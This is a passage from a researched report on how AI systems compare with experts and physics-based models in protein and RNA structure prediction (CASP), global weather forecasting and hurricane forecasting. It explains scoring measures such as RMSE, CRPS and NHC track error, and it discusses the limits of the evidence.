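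The ground truth is also less certain for RNA. Many of the 2022 structures came from cryo-EM maps with a resolution of 4 to 7 Å, too coarse to determine the position of every atom. The assessors therefore also compared the models directly with the maps, which avoids relying on one laboratory's interpretation. But a model squeezed into an unrealistically compact shape can match a map misleadingly well.

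RNA structures may be inherently harder to predict than protein structures, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA predictions are less accurate mainly because training data is scarce. The public archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If they are right, AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins owes a lot to decades of laboratory work that has no equivalent for RNA.

### Antibodies and drug-like molecules

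An antibody is an immune protein that attaches to a specific target, its antigen. The two did not evolve together, so the related sequences AlphaFold relies on contain little information about where they attach.

Eight CASP16 targets contained antibodies or nanobodies, their smaller relatives. The group kozakovvajda did far better on these than the others, with a success rate of over 60% according to the preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. It used a physics-based docking program, which tries out many ways of fitting two molecules together, then sampled and refined the results with several versions of AlphaFold. One success was its prediction of a llama nanobody attached to human haemoglobin.

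This result is tentative because, with eight targets, a single success changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. It is also unclear how much the docking program contributed and how much came from the sampling and refinement with AlphaFold.

Deep learning did lead on drug-like molecules. For the first time, pharmaceutical companies supplied the test data. Roche provided 208 complexes of small molecules with three proteins, and Idorsia provided 20 with a fourth. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it placed the molecules more accurately than the best participating group, kozakovvajda. AutoDock Vina, a popular traditional program, was weaker, mostly because it failed on one of the four sets.

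These complexes were fairly easy to predict because all four proteins are well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held structures of them with other molecules attached. Of the 228 complexes, 189 involved the same protein, autotaxin, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how a method would do on an unfamiliar protein. Even so, the predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy. Selecting good models was again a problem. At least one group had an accurate model for almost every target, but most methods also produced many poor ones.

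### CASP17 in 2026

CASP's organisers wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau", and they designed the 2026 round around the areas where deep learning was failing. They gave immune complexes their own category and kept drug-like molecules, RNA and ensembles. They narrowed the general protein category to difficult proteins: very large assemblies, proteins with few known relatives, and proteins that sit in cell membranes. The choice of membrane proteins is a little surprising, since the overview of the 2024 round had found them no harder to predict than others, though that finding was based on only 15 scoring units over three rounds.

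The mix of targets also shifted. During the season, CASP counted 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. Its joint contest with CAPRI, a sister experiment on protein interactions, listed 54 complexes by the end of July (*Round 65*, 2026).

When CASP asked laboratories for unpublished structures, it offered the rule of thumb that a protein is probably not hard enough if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. Choosing proteins this way makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it makes averages from different rounds even less comparable, because harder proteins could lower scores in 2026 even if every method improved.

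It also weakens the usual correction. If two methods are equally good overall but fail on different proteins, and laboratories donate only the proteins on which the first fails, the second will appear far better. To the extent that laboratories followed the advice, AlphaFold 3 is no longer a neutral baseline for CASP17. ColabFold may not be one either, because it runs AlphaFold 2 and shares many of AlphaFold 3's weaknesses.

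The organisers scheduled the assessors' official results for release on the eve of the CASP17 conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. On 30 November, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places. Their information came from the supercomputer centre.

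By this account, the team ranked first in predicting single proteins, complexes overall, immune complexes and the number of chains in a complex, and in estimating the accuracy of models. On complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, it claimed first place only among servers. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and then selects among their models, which is the step most groups handled badly in 2024.

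The announcement gives no scores, so the first place on immune complexes could reflect a breakthrough or a narrow win among methods that had barely improved. To know whether the plateau has ended, we would need the accuracy of the 2026 models and the score of an older method on the same targets, preferably a method that wasn't used to choose those targets.

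## Global weather forecasts: learned models against physics-based models

In global weather forecasting, AI systems had to beat other computer programs, whereas AlphaFold 2 had to beat teams of specialists at CASP. People had long since stopped producing better ten-day global forecasts by hand than computers did. A global forecast covers temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at many heights over the whole planet, in steps of a few hours for ten days or more. Physics-based models, which compute the future atmosphere from equations of motion and heat, have been the main tool of weather forecasting since the 1950s, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026) in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*.

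Forecasts on this task were therefore "above human" well before machine learning, and meteorologists went on measuring progress without trouble. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, put the traditional pace at one day per decade, meaning that today's six-day forecast is about as good as the five-day forecast of ten years ago. (People do still correct model output for local forecasts, but that is a different task.)

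Learned models are neural networks that predict the weather using patterns found in decades of past weather. They are usually compared with the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble, called ENS. The ensemble is a set of 50 forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, and its spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

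### The analysis as ground truth

Weather stations, balloons and satellites don't measure every point on a global grid. To fill the gaps, meteorologists take a short forecast from a physics-based model and adjust it to fit the latest observations. The result, called an analysis, is the usual ground truth for global forecasts. A reanalysis does the same for past decades with one fixed version of the model. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which is also a common ground truth. The other common one is HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere at hour zero of each HRES forecast.

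ERA5 and HRES-fc0 only approximate the real atmosphere and contain errors, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out. These errors matter most for rare events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted how often a place on land was hotter in 2022 than at any time from 1979 to 2017 for the same month and hour. ERA5 gave 622,799 cases and HRES-fc0 gave 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

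A model also tends to score better against an analysis it helped to produce, because the two share systematic errors. Researchers often respond by scoring each model against its own analysis, but then the ground truth differs between models. Weather stations provide a more independent check, although each measures conditions at only one location.

ECMWF's *AIFS* (2024) notes that learned models also need an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, as their starting point. That estimate still depends on a physics-based model, so a learned model that outperforms a physics-based one has improved only the step that predicts future weather from it.

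### Three measures of error

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) works the same way for a global field as it did for temperatures in Oklahoma City, but it covers a whole grid. Grid cells shrink towards the poles, so meteorologists weight each squared error by the area of its cell. Suppose a forecast is off by 1 °C in a cell at the equator and by 3 °C in a cell at 60° north, which has half the area. The weighted mean square is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 9) ÷ 1.5 = 3.67, and its square root, the RMSE, is 1.9 °C, compared with 2.2 °C without the weights.

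Anomaly correlation measures whether a forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. Meteorologists subtract the long-term average for the place and date from both the forecast and the analysis, then correlate what remains, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that Norway will be colder than Spain. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. If three cities are 2 °C above normal, 1 °C below and 3 °C above, and the forecast gives departures of +1, −0.5 and +1.5 °C, the anomaly correlation is 1 even though every predicted departure is half the true size. The RMSE does reflect these errors, at 1.1 °C.

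The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the standard measure for ensembles:

CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average covers every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. The table shows scores for two ensembles of four temperature forecasts, one cautious and one confident, under two possible outcomes.

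| Ensemble (°C) | CRPS if it reaches 21 °C | CRPS if it reaches 24 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 22, 24 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 23, 24, 24, 25 | 2.63 | 0.13 |

For the first ensemble and an outcome of 21 °C, the members miss by 3, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 2. The average distance between members is 2.5, so the score is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The confident ensemble scores very well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for "will the temperature exceed this threshold?" added up over all thresholds, and it is proper for the same reason. Researchers usually adjust the second term so that an ensemble's score doesn't improve merely because it has more members.

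### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, produces a single ten-day forecast on a 0.25° grid (about 28 km at the equator) in less than a minute. According to *GraphCast* (preprint 2022, journal version 2023), the model beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, such as temperature 5 km up, six days ahead.

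GenCast, the company's next major model, produces an ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023; journal version 2024) reported in *GenCast* that the model outperformed ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and produced a 15-day ensemble in eight minutes. This was one of the comparisons that used two ground truths, as the developers scored GenCast against ERA5 and ENS against HRES-fc0.

ECMWF then built its own learned models and began running them alongside the IFS. The single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the single-forecast version outperforms the IFS on the "vast majority" of variables and lead times, but its summary gives no percentage. A later version that also predicts ocean waves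 cut wave-height error by about 10% compared with ECMWF's operational wave model. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) equates this with gaining roughly one day of lead time. This result is stronger than most because the developers checked it against buoy and satellite observations.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 followed in 2025. Its developers compared it with GenCast, another learned model, and found that it had a better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures near the ground over land in 2022. Its CRPS three days ahead was 25% lower than the ensemble's. A simple statistical correction lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14%, so more than half of the gain was available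 without a learned weather model.

| Learned model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Best physics-based single forecasts | Better on 90% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast | ENS, physics-based | Better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS, single forecast | IFS, physics-based | Better on the "vast majority" |
| WeatherNext 2 | GenCast, learned | Better on 99.9% of targets |
| WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2, learned | Better on most upper-air targets and on all surface variables |

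The share of targets won doesn't show how large the wins were. The targets also overlap heavily. A model that is good at predicting temperature five days ahead will probably be good at it five and a half days ahead, so the 1,320 targets amount to far fewer than 1,320 independent tests.

The size of the error shows progress more clearly. WeatherNext 3, which Google DeepMind described in September 2026, reduced the CRPS of upper-air variables by roughly 5% compared with WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues equate this with six extra hours of lead time at the same accuracy. WeatherNext 2 was a little over a year old, so the recent pace is about double the traditional rate of one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. WeatherNext 3 also takes in satellite images directly and learns from station readings as well as analyses. At airport weather stations held out of training, its CRPS for temperature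 was up to 40% lower than that of ENS at short lead times.

These figures come from the model's developers, but they included a test on current forecasts. From 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat the second version of ECMWF's learned ensemble by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. The test covered only six weeks, and each model was again scored against its own version of the analysis.

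Other comparisons have been less favourable to learned models. Kocsis and Baran scored ECMWF's two ensembles against wind measurements at 9,246 stations from September to November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was more accurate at every lead time, and the learned one had a CRPS about 4% higher. In ECMWF's evaluation, which covered an earlier period and different stations, the learned ensemble was better on wind in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. The physics-based model's finer grid, 9 km against about 30 km, may explain part of its advantage at individual stations. Both raw ensembles did worse than a simple baseline made from the last 50 wind readings at the same station. After statistical correction, both beat that baseline for up to 11 days ahead, and the physics-based forecasts were significantly better than the learned ones mainly in the first four days.

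*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project backed by the World Meteorological Organization that compared single forecasts from national weather services for 2024. Services that adopted GraphCast's design matched the RMSE of ECMWF's physics-based model for temperature about 5 km up. This was a large improvement for them, because ECMWF's model had been clearly ahead of their physics-based models. ECMWF's own learned model did even better.

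### How a better score can be a worse forecast

Suppose a storm brings winds of 40 m/s to one cell in a row of ten, while the other nine have 10 m/s. One forecast predicts the storm at full strength but puts it in the next cell. Another spreads it over the correct cell and its two neighbours, at 20 m/s each. A third predicts no storm.

| Forecast | Errors (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | Predicts winds above 30 m/s? |
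|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp storm, one cell off | −30, +30 | 13.4 | Yes |
| Blurred storm | −20, +10, +10 | 7.7 | No |
| No storm | −30 | 9.5 | No |

The sharp forecast has the worst score, although it is the only one that would prompt a warning. It is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast that leaves out the storm is penalized only for the miss.

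A model trained to minimise squared error learns to blur its forecasts. If the storm is equally likely to strike any of the three cells, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the three possibilities. That average is the blurred storm, which the atmosphere never produces. The blurred forecast's squared errors always add up to 600. A sharp forecast for the middle cell scores 0 one time in three and 1,800 the other two times, an average of 1,200.

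McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found the effect in real forecasts. They measured the energy of winds at an altitude of about 10 km, across different scales, in ten-day forecasts. Every learned model had too little energy at scales below about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model had the lowest temperature RMSE of all beyond day seven because it suppressed features it couldn't predict. Its energy deficit began at around 8,000 km, the scale of the largest weather patterns.

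The project also included hybrids, in which a learned forecast steers the large-scale pattern of a physics-based model and the model's equations produce the smaller scales. The hybrids had much more realistic small-scale winds than the learned models that steered them, but their temperature RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 °C higher. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider competitive RMSE and anomaly correlation scores necessary but not sufficient for a good learned model.

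Ensembles avoid much of the problem. In the storm example, an ensemble can have one member for each possible position, each showing the storm at full strength. The average of the members is still blurred, but a forecaster can see a one-in-three chance of 40 m/s in each of those cells, and the CRPS rewards that. GenCast and the WeatherNext models are ensembles, so they don't necessarily have the smoothing found in single forecasts.

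### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model's average score over a year is a poor measure of its accuracy on the rare days when a forecast matters most. Learned models have a particular reason to struggle with record-breaking weather, because they are trained on past weather, which by definition includes no local example as extreme as a new record. Physics-based models use the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record.

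Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind from HRES and three learned models that issue single forecasts: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Their paper, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), was later published in a journal as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each grid cell and month, they took the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and identified values that exceeded it in 2018 and 2020. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

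Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models were more accurate on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap on the models' predictions and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

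Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the study, told Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who wasn't involved in the study, noted that the three learned models belonged to an older generation.

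Two preprints of October 2026 dispute the conclusion. They first object that the comparison was unequal, because a learned model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, while HRES predicts a single possible outcome, which can be extreme. Their second objection is that the cases were selected by outcome. If every day had an even chance of reaching 38 °C or 42 °C, the ideal average forecast would always be 40 °C. On the days that reached 42 °C, that forecast would always be 2 degrees too low, while a constant forecast of 42 °C would appear perfect. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. HRES also did better on that test, so selection can't explain the whole result. Selection does weaken the argument from growing errors, because even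 an ideal average forecast would fall further short in more extreme cases.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* tried to separate the information in a forecast from the size of the departures from normal it predicts. It applied the same kind of statistical recalibration to every forecast before scoring it. For example, if a model always predicts half the true departure, doubling its predicted departures corrects the error. After recalibration, forecasts from learned models often contained more information about extremes than those from the physics-based HRES. However, the recalibration used the same data as the test, so a real forecaster would gain less from it.

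Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and with a statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Forecasts of record heat | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
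| Brier skill score, three days ahead | 0 (reference) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The corrected forecasts missed as few records as the learned ones, but partly because they predicted too many, about 1.4 for every one that occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. In London on 19 July 2022, a day of record heat, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the raw physics-based ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

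These scores used HRES-fc0 as the ground truth, and WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had both been fine-tuned on it. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, most of the advantage on records disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. The older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 and lost when scored against HRES-fc0. To some extent, each learned model had learned the quirks of its own ground truth. The check against 5,778 weather stations is more informative, and there WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. It still missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

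Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also for 2022. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18–34% on heat and 34–41% on cold two days ahead, and by 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold ten days ahead. On wind, three learned ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's two days ahead, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

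They also broke the scores down by whether a record occurred. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. When a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Avoiding false alarms matters in forecasting rare events, but the 3% figure is more relevant to whether the model will catch the next heatwave. For the most extreme cold, all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the records that occurred. The dataset contained only 28 of the most extreme heat cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, so the large gains reported for them are weak evidence.

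Van Velthoven and colleagues then reran the earlier comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same ground truth. Two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the ground truth, but HRES had the smallest errors when HRES-fc0 was. Zhang and colleagues had also run a test with a common ground truth, HRES-fc0, so their ranking for temperature depends on which reconstruction of the atmosphere is closer to reality. Their finding on wind depended less on the choice of ground truth, since HRES was more accurate about the strength of observed wind records under every combination.

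The evidence from 2022 contradicts the general claim that learned models can't forecast beyond the historical record, at least for temperature and for ensembles. But it covers only one year, and neither preprint tested rain. Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 on rain, but only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare to compare reliably.

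## Hurricane forecasts: Google DeepMind's model against the National Hurricane Center

Hurricane forecasting allows a direct comparison between AI and human forecasters that global weather forecasting lacks. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast for every tropical cyclone (a hurricane or a weaker storm of the same kind) in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its specialists consult many models but decide on the forecast themselves. After each season, NHC scores the official forecast and the models on the same storms. In 2025 the models included an AI system from Google DeepMind, which NHC labels GDMI. GDMI predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times, but it was no better overall at predicting their strength.

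### How NHC scores a forecast

Every six hours, NHC forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main errors. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed, in knots (nautical miles per hour). The actual values come from the "best track", a slightly smoothed history of the storm that NHC reconstructs afterwards.

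The no-skill reference for track is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without information about the surrounding atmosphere. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the reference for intensity.

These references help to separate a bad forecast from a difficult season. In the Atlantic, the skill score for official intensity forecasts three days ahead improved from 0.43 in 2020–2024 to 0.50 in 2025, even though the error rose from an average of 10.9 knots to 15.8. The reference error rose more, from 19.2 knots to 31.6. The 2025 season had three hurricanes in Category 5, the strongest class, and 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours.

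The references measure difficulty better for some forecasts than for others. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the error of official one-day track forecasts, but only 23% for five-day forecasts.

NHC also compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, which meteorologists call a homogeneous sample. This matters in 2025 because GDMI wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific. In the eastern Pacific, the official track error at five days was 100 nautical miles over the whole season, but 112 on the cases that GDMI also forecast. GDMI's error was 87, which is 22% lower than the official error on the same cases. Comparing it with the season-long figure would reduce that advantage to 13%.

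The forecasters' deadline creates another problem. NHC releases its forecast based on 12:00 UTC conditions at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, isn't ready until about 16:00. So NHC takes the 06:00 run, smooths it and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. If that run put the storm 20 nautical miles too far west at 12:00, the rest of its predicted track moves east by about the same distance.

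NHC scores these adjusted versions, so a model gets no credit for a forecast that arrived too late to use. The adjustment corrects the storm's starting point but doesn't add new observations of the surrounding atmosphere. Forecasters can look at the latest satellite images and aircraft reports, so if anything the procedure favours them.

### The 2025 results

GDMI is the average of an ensemble of forecasts. The tables compare it with the official forecast, the GFS and HCCA. HCCA is a consensus aid that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their known biases. It was the most accurate of NHC's main consensus aids for Atlantic tracks in 2025.

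| Atlantic track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| GDMI | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| HCCA | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| No-skill reference | 41.0 | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
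| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

| Eastern Pacific track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| GDMI | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| HCCA | 17.9 | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| GFS | 19.1 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |
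| No-skill reference | 32.4 | 71.6 | 149.0 | 230.9 | 323.2 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 180 | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. This understates the result, because GDMI's error was 15–18% lower from 24 to 72 hours. The gap looks smaller when they plot skill against the CLIPER5 baseline, because both forecasts remove most of CLIPER5's very large error. Three days ahead, the official forecast has a skill score of 0.72 and GDMI has 0.77.

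In the eastern Pacific, GDMI was about as accurate as the official forecast for the first day and a half. After that its error was lower, by 14% at three days and 27% at four. The human forecasters' average track errors from 24 to 120 hours that year were themselves the lowest NHC had ever recorded in that ocean, although the storms were also somewhat easier than usual to predict.

The results for intensity were less favourable to GDMI.

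| Intensity error, 2025 (knots) | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic: GDMI | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic: HCCA | 7.0 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Atlantic: GFS | 8.2 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
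| Eastern Pacific: GDMI | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific: HCCA | 5.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Eastern Pacific: GFS | 7.5 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI had a lower intensity error than the official forecast at 36, 48 and 60 hours. They tied at 72 hours, and the official forecast was better at the other four lead times. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI's error was 8–27% higher than the official forecast's at all eight lead times. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the Miami television station's hurricane specialist, claims that GDMI beat the official intensity forecast across most forecast periods. NHC's final figures don't support that in either ocean.

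### Why another AI model failed on intensity

According to Local 10, the European Centre's learned model, AIFS, had lower track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific during the 2025 season, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the no-skill reference.

AIFS learned from the ERA5 reanalysis, whose grid is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. Training it to minimise error also tends to blur the storms it forecasts, which weakens them further. Google DeepMind trained its model on ERA5 too, but added an archive of the positions and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 past storms.

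Physics-based models can also forecast intensity poorly. The European Centre's had little or no intensity skill in the Atlantic in 2025 and none in the eastern Pacific. Meteorologists had generally relied on specialised high-resolution models for intensity, because the processes that strengthen a hurricane take place on small scales around its core. GDMI matched or beat those models at many lead times in 2025, using a grid of about 28 km. Its developers say they don't fully understand how it does so well at that resolution.

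The European Centre has since developed a correction for AIFS. In August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) described AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength. A preprint on the correction, *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026), reports that it makes AIFS competitive with the best operational forecasts of maximum wind and minimum pressure from 12 hours to seven days ahead. Claude Fable 5, a large language model, designed and built the whole correction system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

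The correction reduced AIFS's intensity error by a factor of three on storms from 2025, but this was a test on past storms. The correction also applies so far only to the single forecast, not to the AIFS ensemble, which forecasters find more useful. The result still suggests that AIFS's failure on intensity is fairly easy to fix.

### Evidence from other seasons

*Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, also tested GDMI on earlier storms, under the name WeatherNext Cyclones. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, the model's forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 gained more than a day of lead time over other leading models on track, intensity and the extent of strong winds, so its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the other models' two-day forecasts.

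That gain is over other models, and GDMI's lead over human forecasters is smaller. In the Atlantic in 2025, GDMI's track error at three days was roughly the same as that of the European Centre's physics-based model at two days, which agrees with the paper. The National Hurricane Center's official forecast reached the same error at about 63 hours, so GDMI was about nine hours ahead of it.

An outside benchmark supports the result for storm tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) compared several AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. FGN, the DeepMind design that WeatherNext Cyclones uses, gave better probability forecasts of a storm's location for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025. The AI models still had weaknesses in forecasting intensity and in how well an ensemble's spread reflected its uncertainty.

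GDMI again led in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at most lead times, by as much as 30% at five days, and beat those of every other publicly available model. On intensity, GDMI was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate. The figures cover only part of the season, so NHC's final report may change them.

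Some of the people who score these forecasts have worked with Google DeepMind. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and Cangialosi and Martinez are also the first two names on NHC's verification report. This overlap is a reason to want outside checks, but the scoring leaves little room for judgement once the forecasts and the best track are fixed, and NHC was also scoring its own forecasters.

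### Did GDMI pass the forecasters?

There is good evidence that GDMI has overtaken the official forecast in predicting hurricane tracks. The forecasters were still better overall at predicting intensity in 2025, but the 2026 figures suggest a near tie.

But NHC began using the new AI models as guidance for its operational forecasts during the 2025 season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). The official forecast therefore no longer measures what people can do without AI, because the forecasters GDMI was compared with could often see its previous forecast.

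GDMI's guidance may have made the official forecast more accurate, in which case GDMI's lead over the same forecasters working without AI would be larger than the tables show. Over 2023–2025 as a whole, the official track forecast was about as accurate as HCCA. In 2025 alone, it was 7–8% more accurate than HCCA three days ahead in both oceans. GDMI's guidance could explain the improvement, but one season is weak evidence, and NHC has not published a version of its forecasts made without AI.

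The comparison also doesn't show how well forecasters can do with GDMI's help. They could have lowered their average track error by issuing its adjusted track unchanged whenever it arrived in time. But in 2025 they had good reason to be cautious about a new model with no record in live use, and forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive on time. They had less reason to be cautious in 2026, when they already knew how well GDMI had done.

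Hogsett says verification over many storms shows the official forecast to be "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". That fits the three-year comparison of Atlantic track forecasts, which doesn't include GDMI, but not the 2025 track results, in which GDMI had a lower error than the official forecast in 13 of 16 combinations of ocean and lead time.

Small samples are another reason for caution. The NHC issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025, compared with a long-term average of about 325. Forecasts made six hours apart also tend to share errors, because they are for the same storm in nearly the same weather. The 103 Atlantic forecasts at 72 hours come from about a dozen storms at most, and the 59 at 120 hours amount to about 15 days of forecasting.

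One storm can therefore change a season's average error. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, raised the GFS's average Atlantic track error by roughly 20–30% at lead times of four to seven days.

The differences between the two oceans also suggest that luck affects the results at individual lead times. In the Atlantic, GDMI's advantage was large from one to three days and disappeared by five days. In the eastern Pacific, it was absent at one day and largest at four and five days. Neither pattern deserves much weight. GDMI's overall advantage in track forecasts is better supported, because it appeared in both oceans in 2025 and again in the 2026 figures.

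### What the error does not count

An average track error gives the same weight to a storm far out at sea and one approaching a city. It also scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for changing its prediction back and forth.

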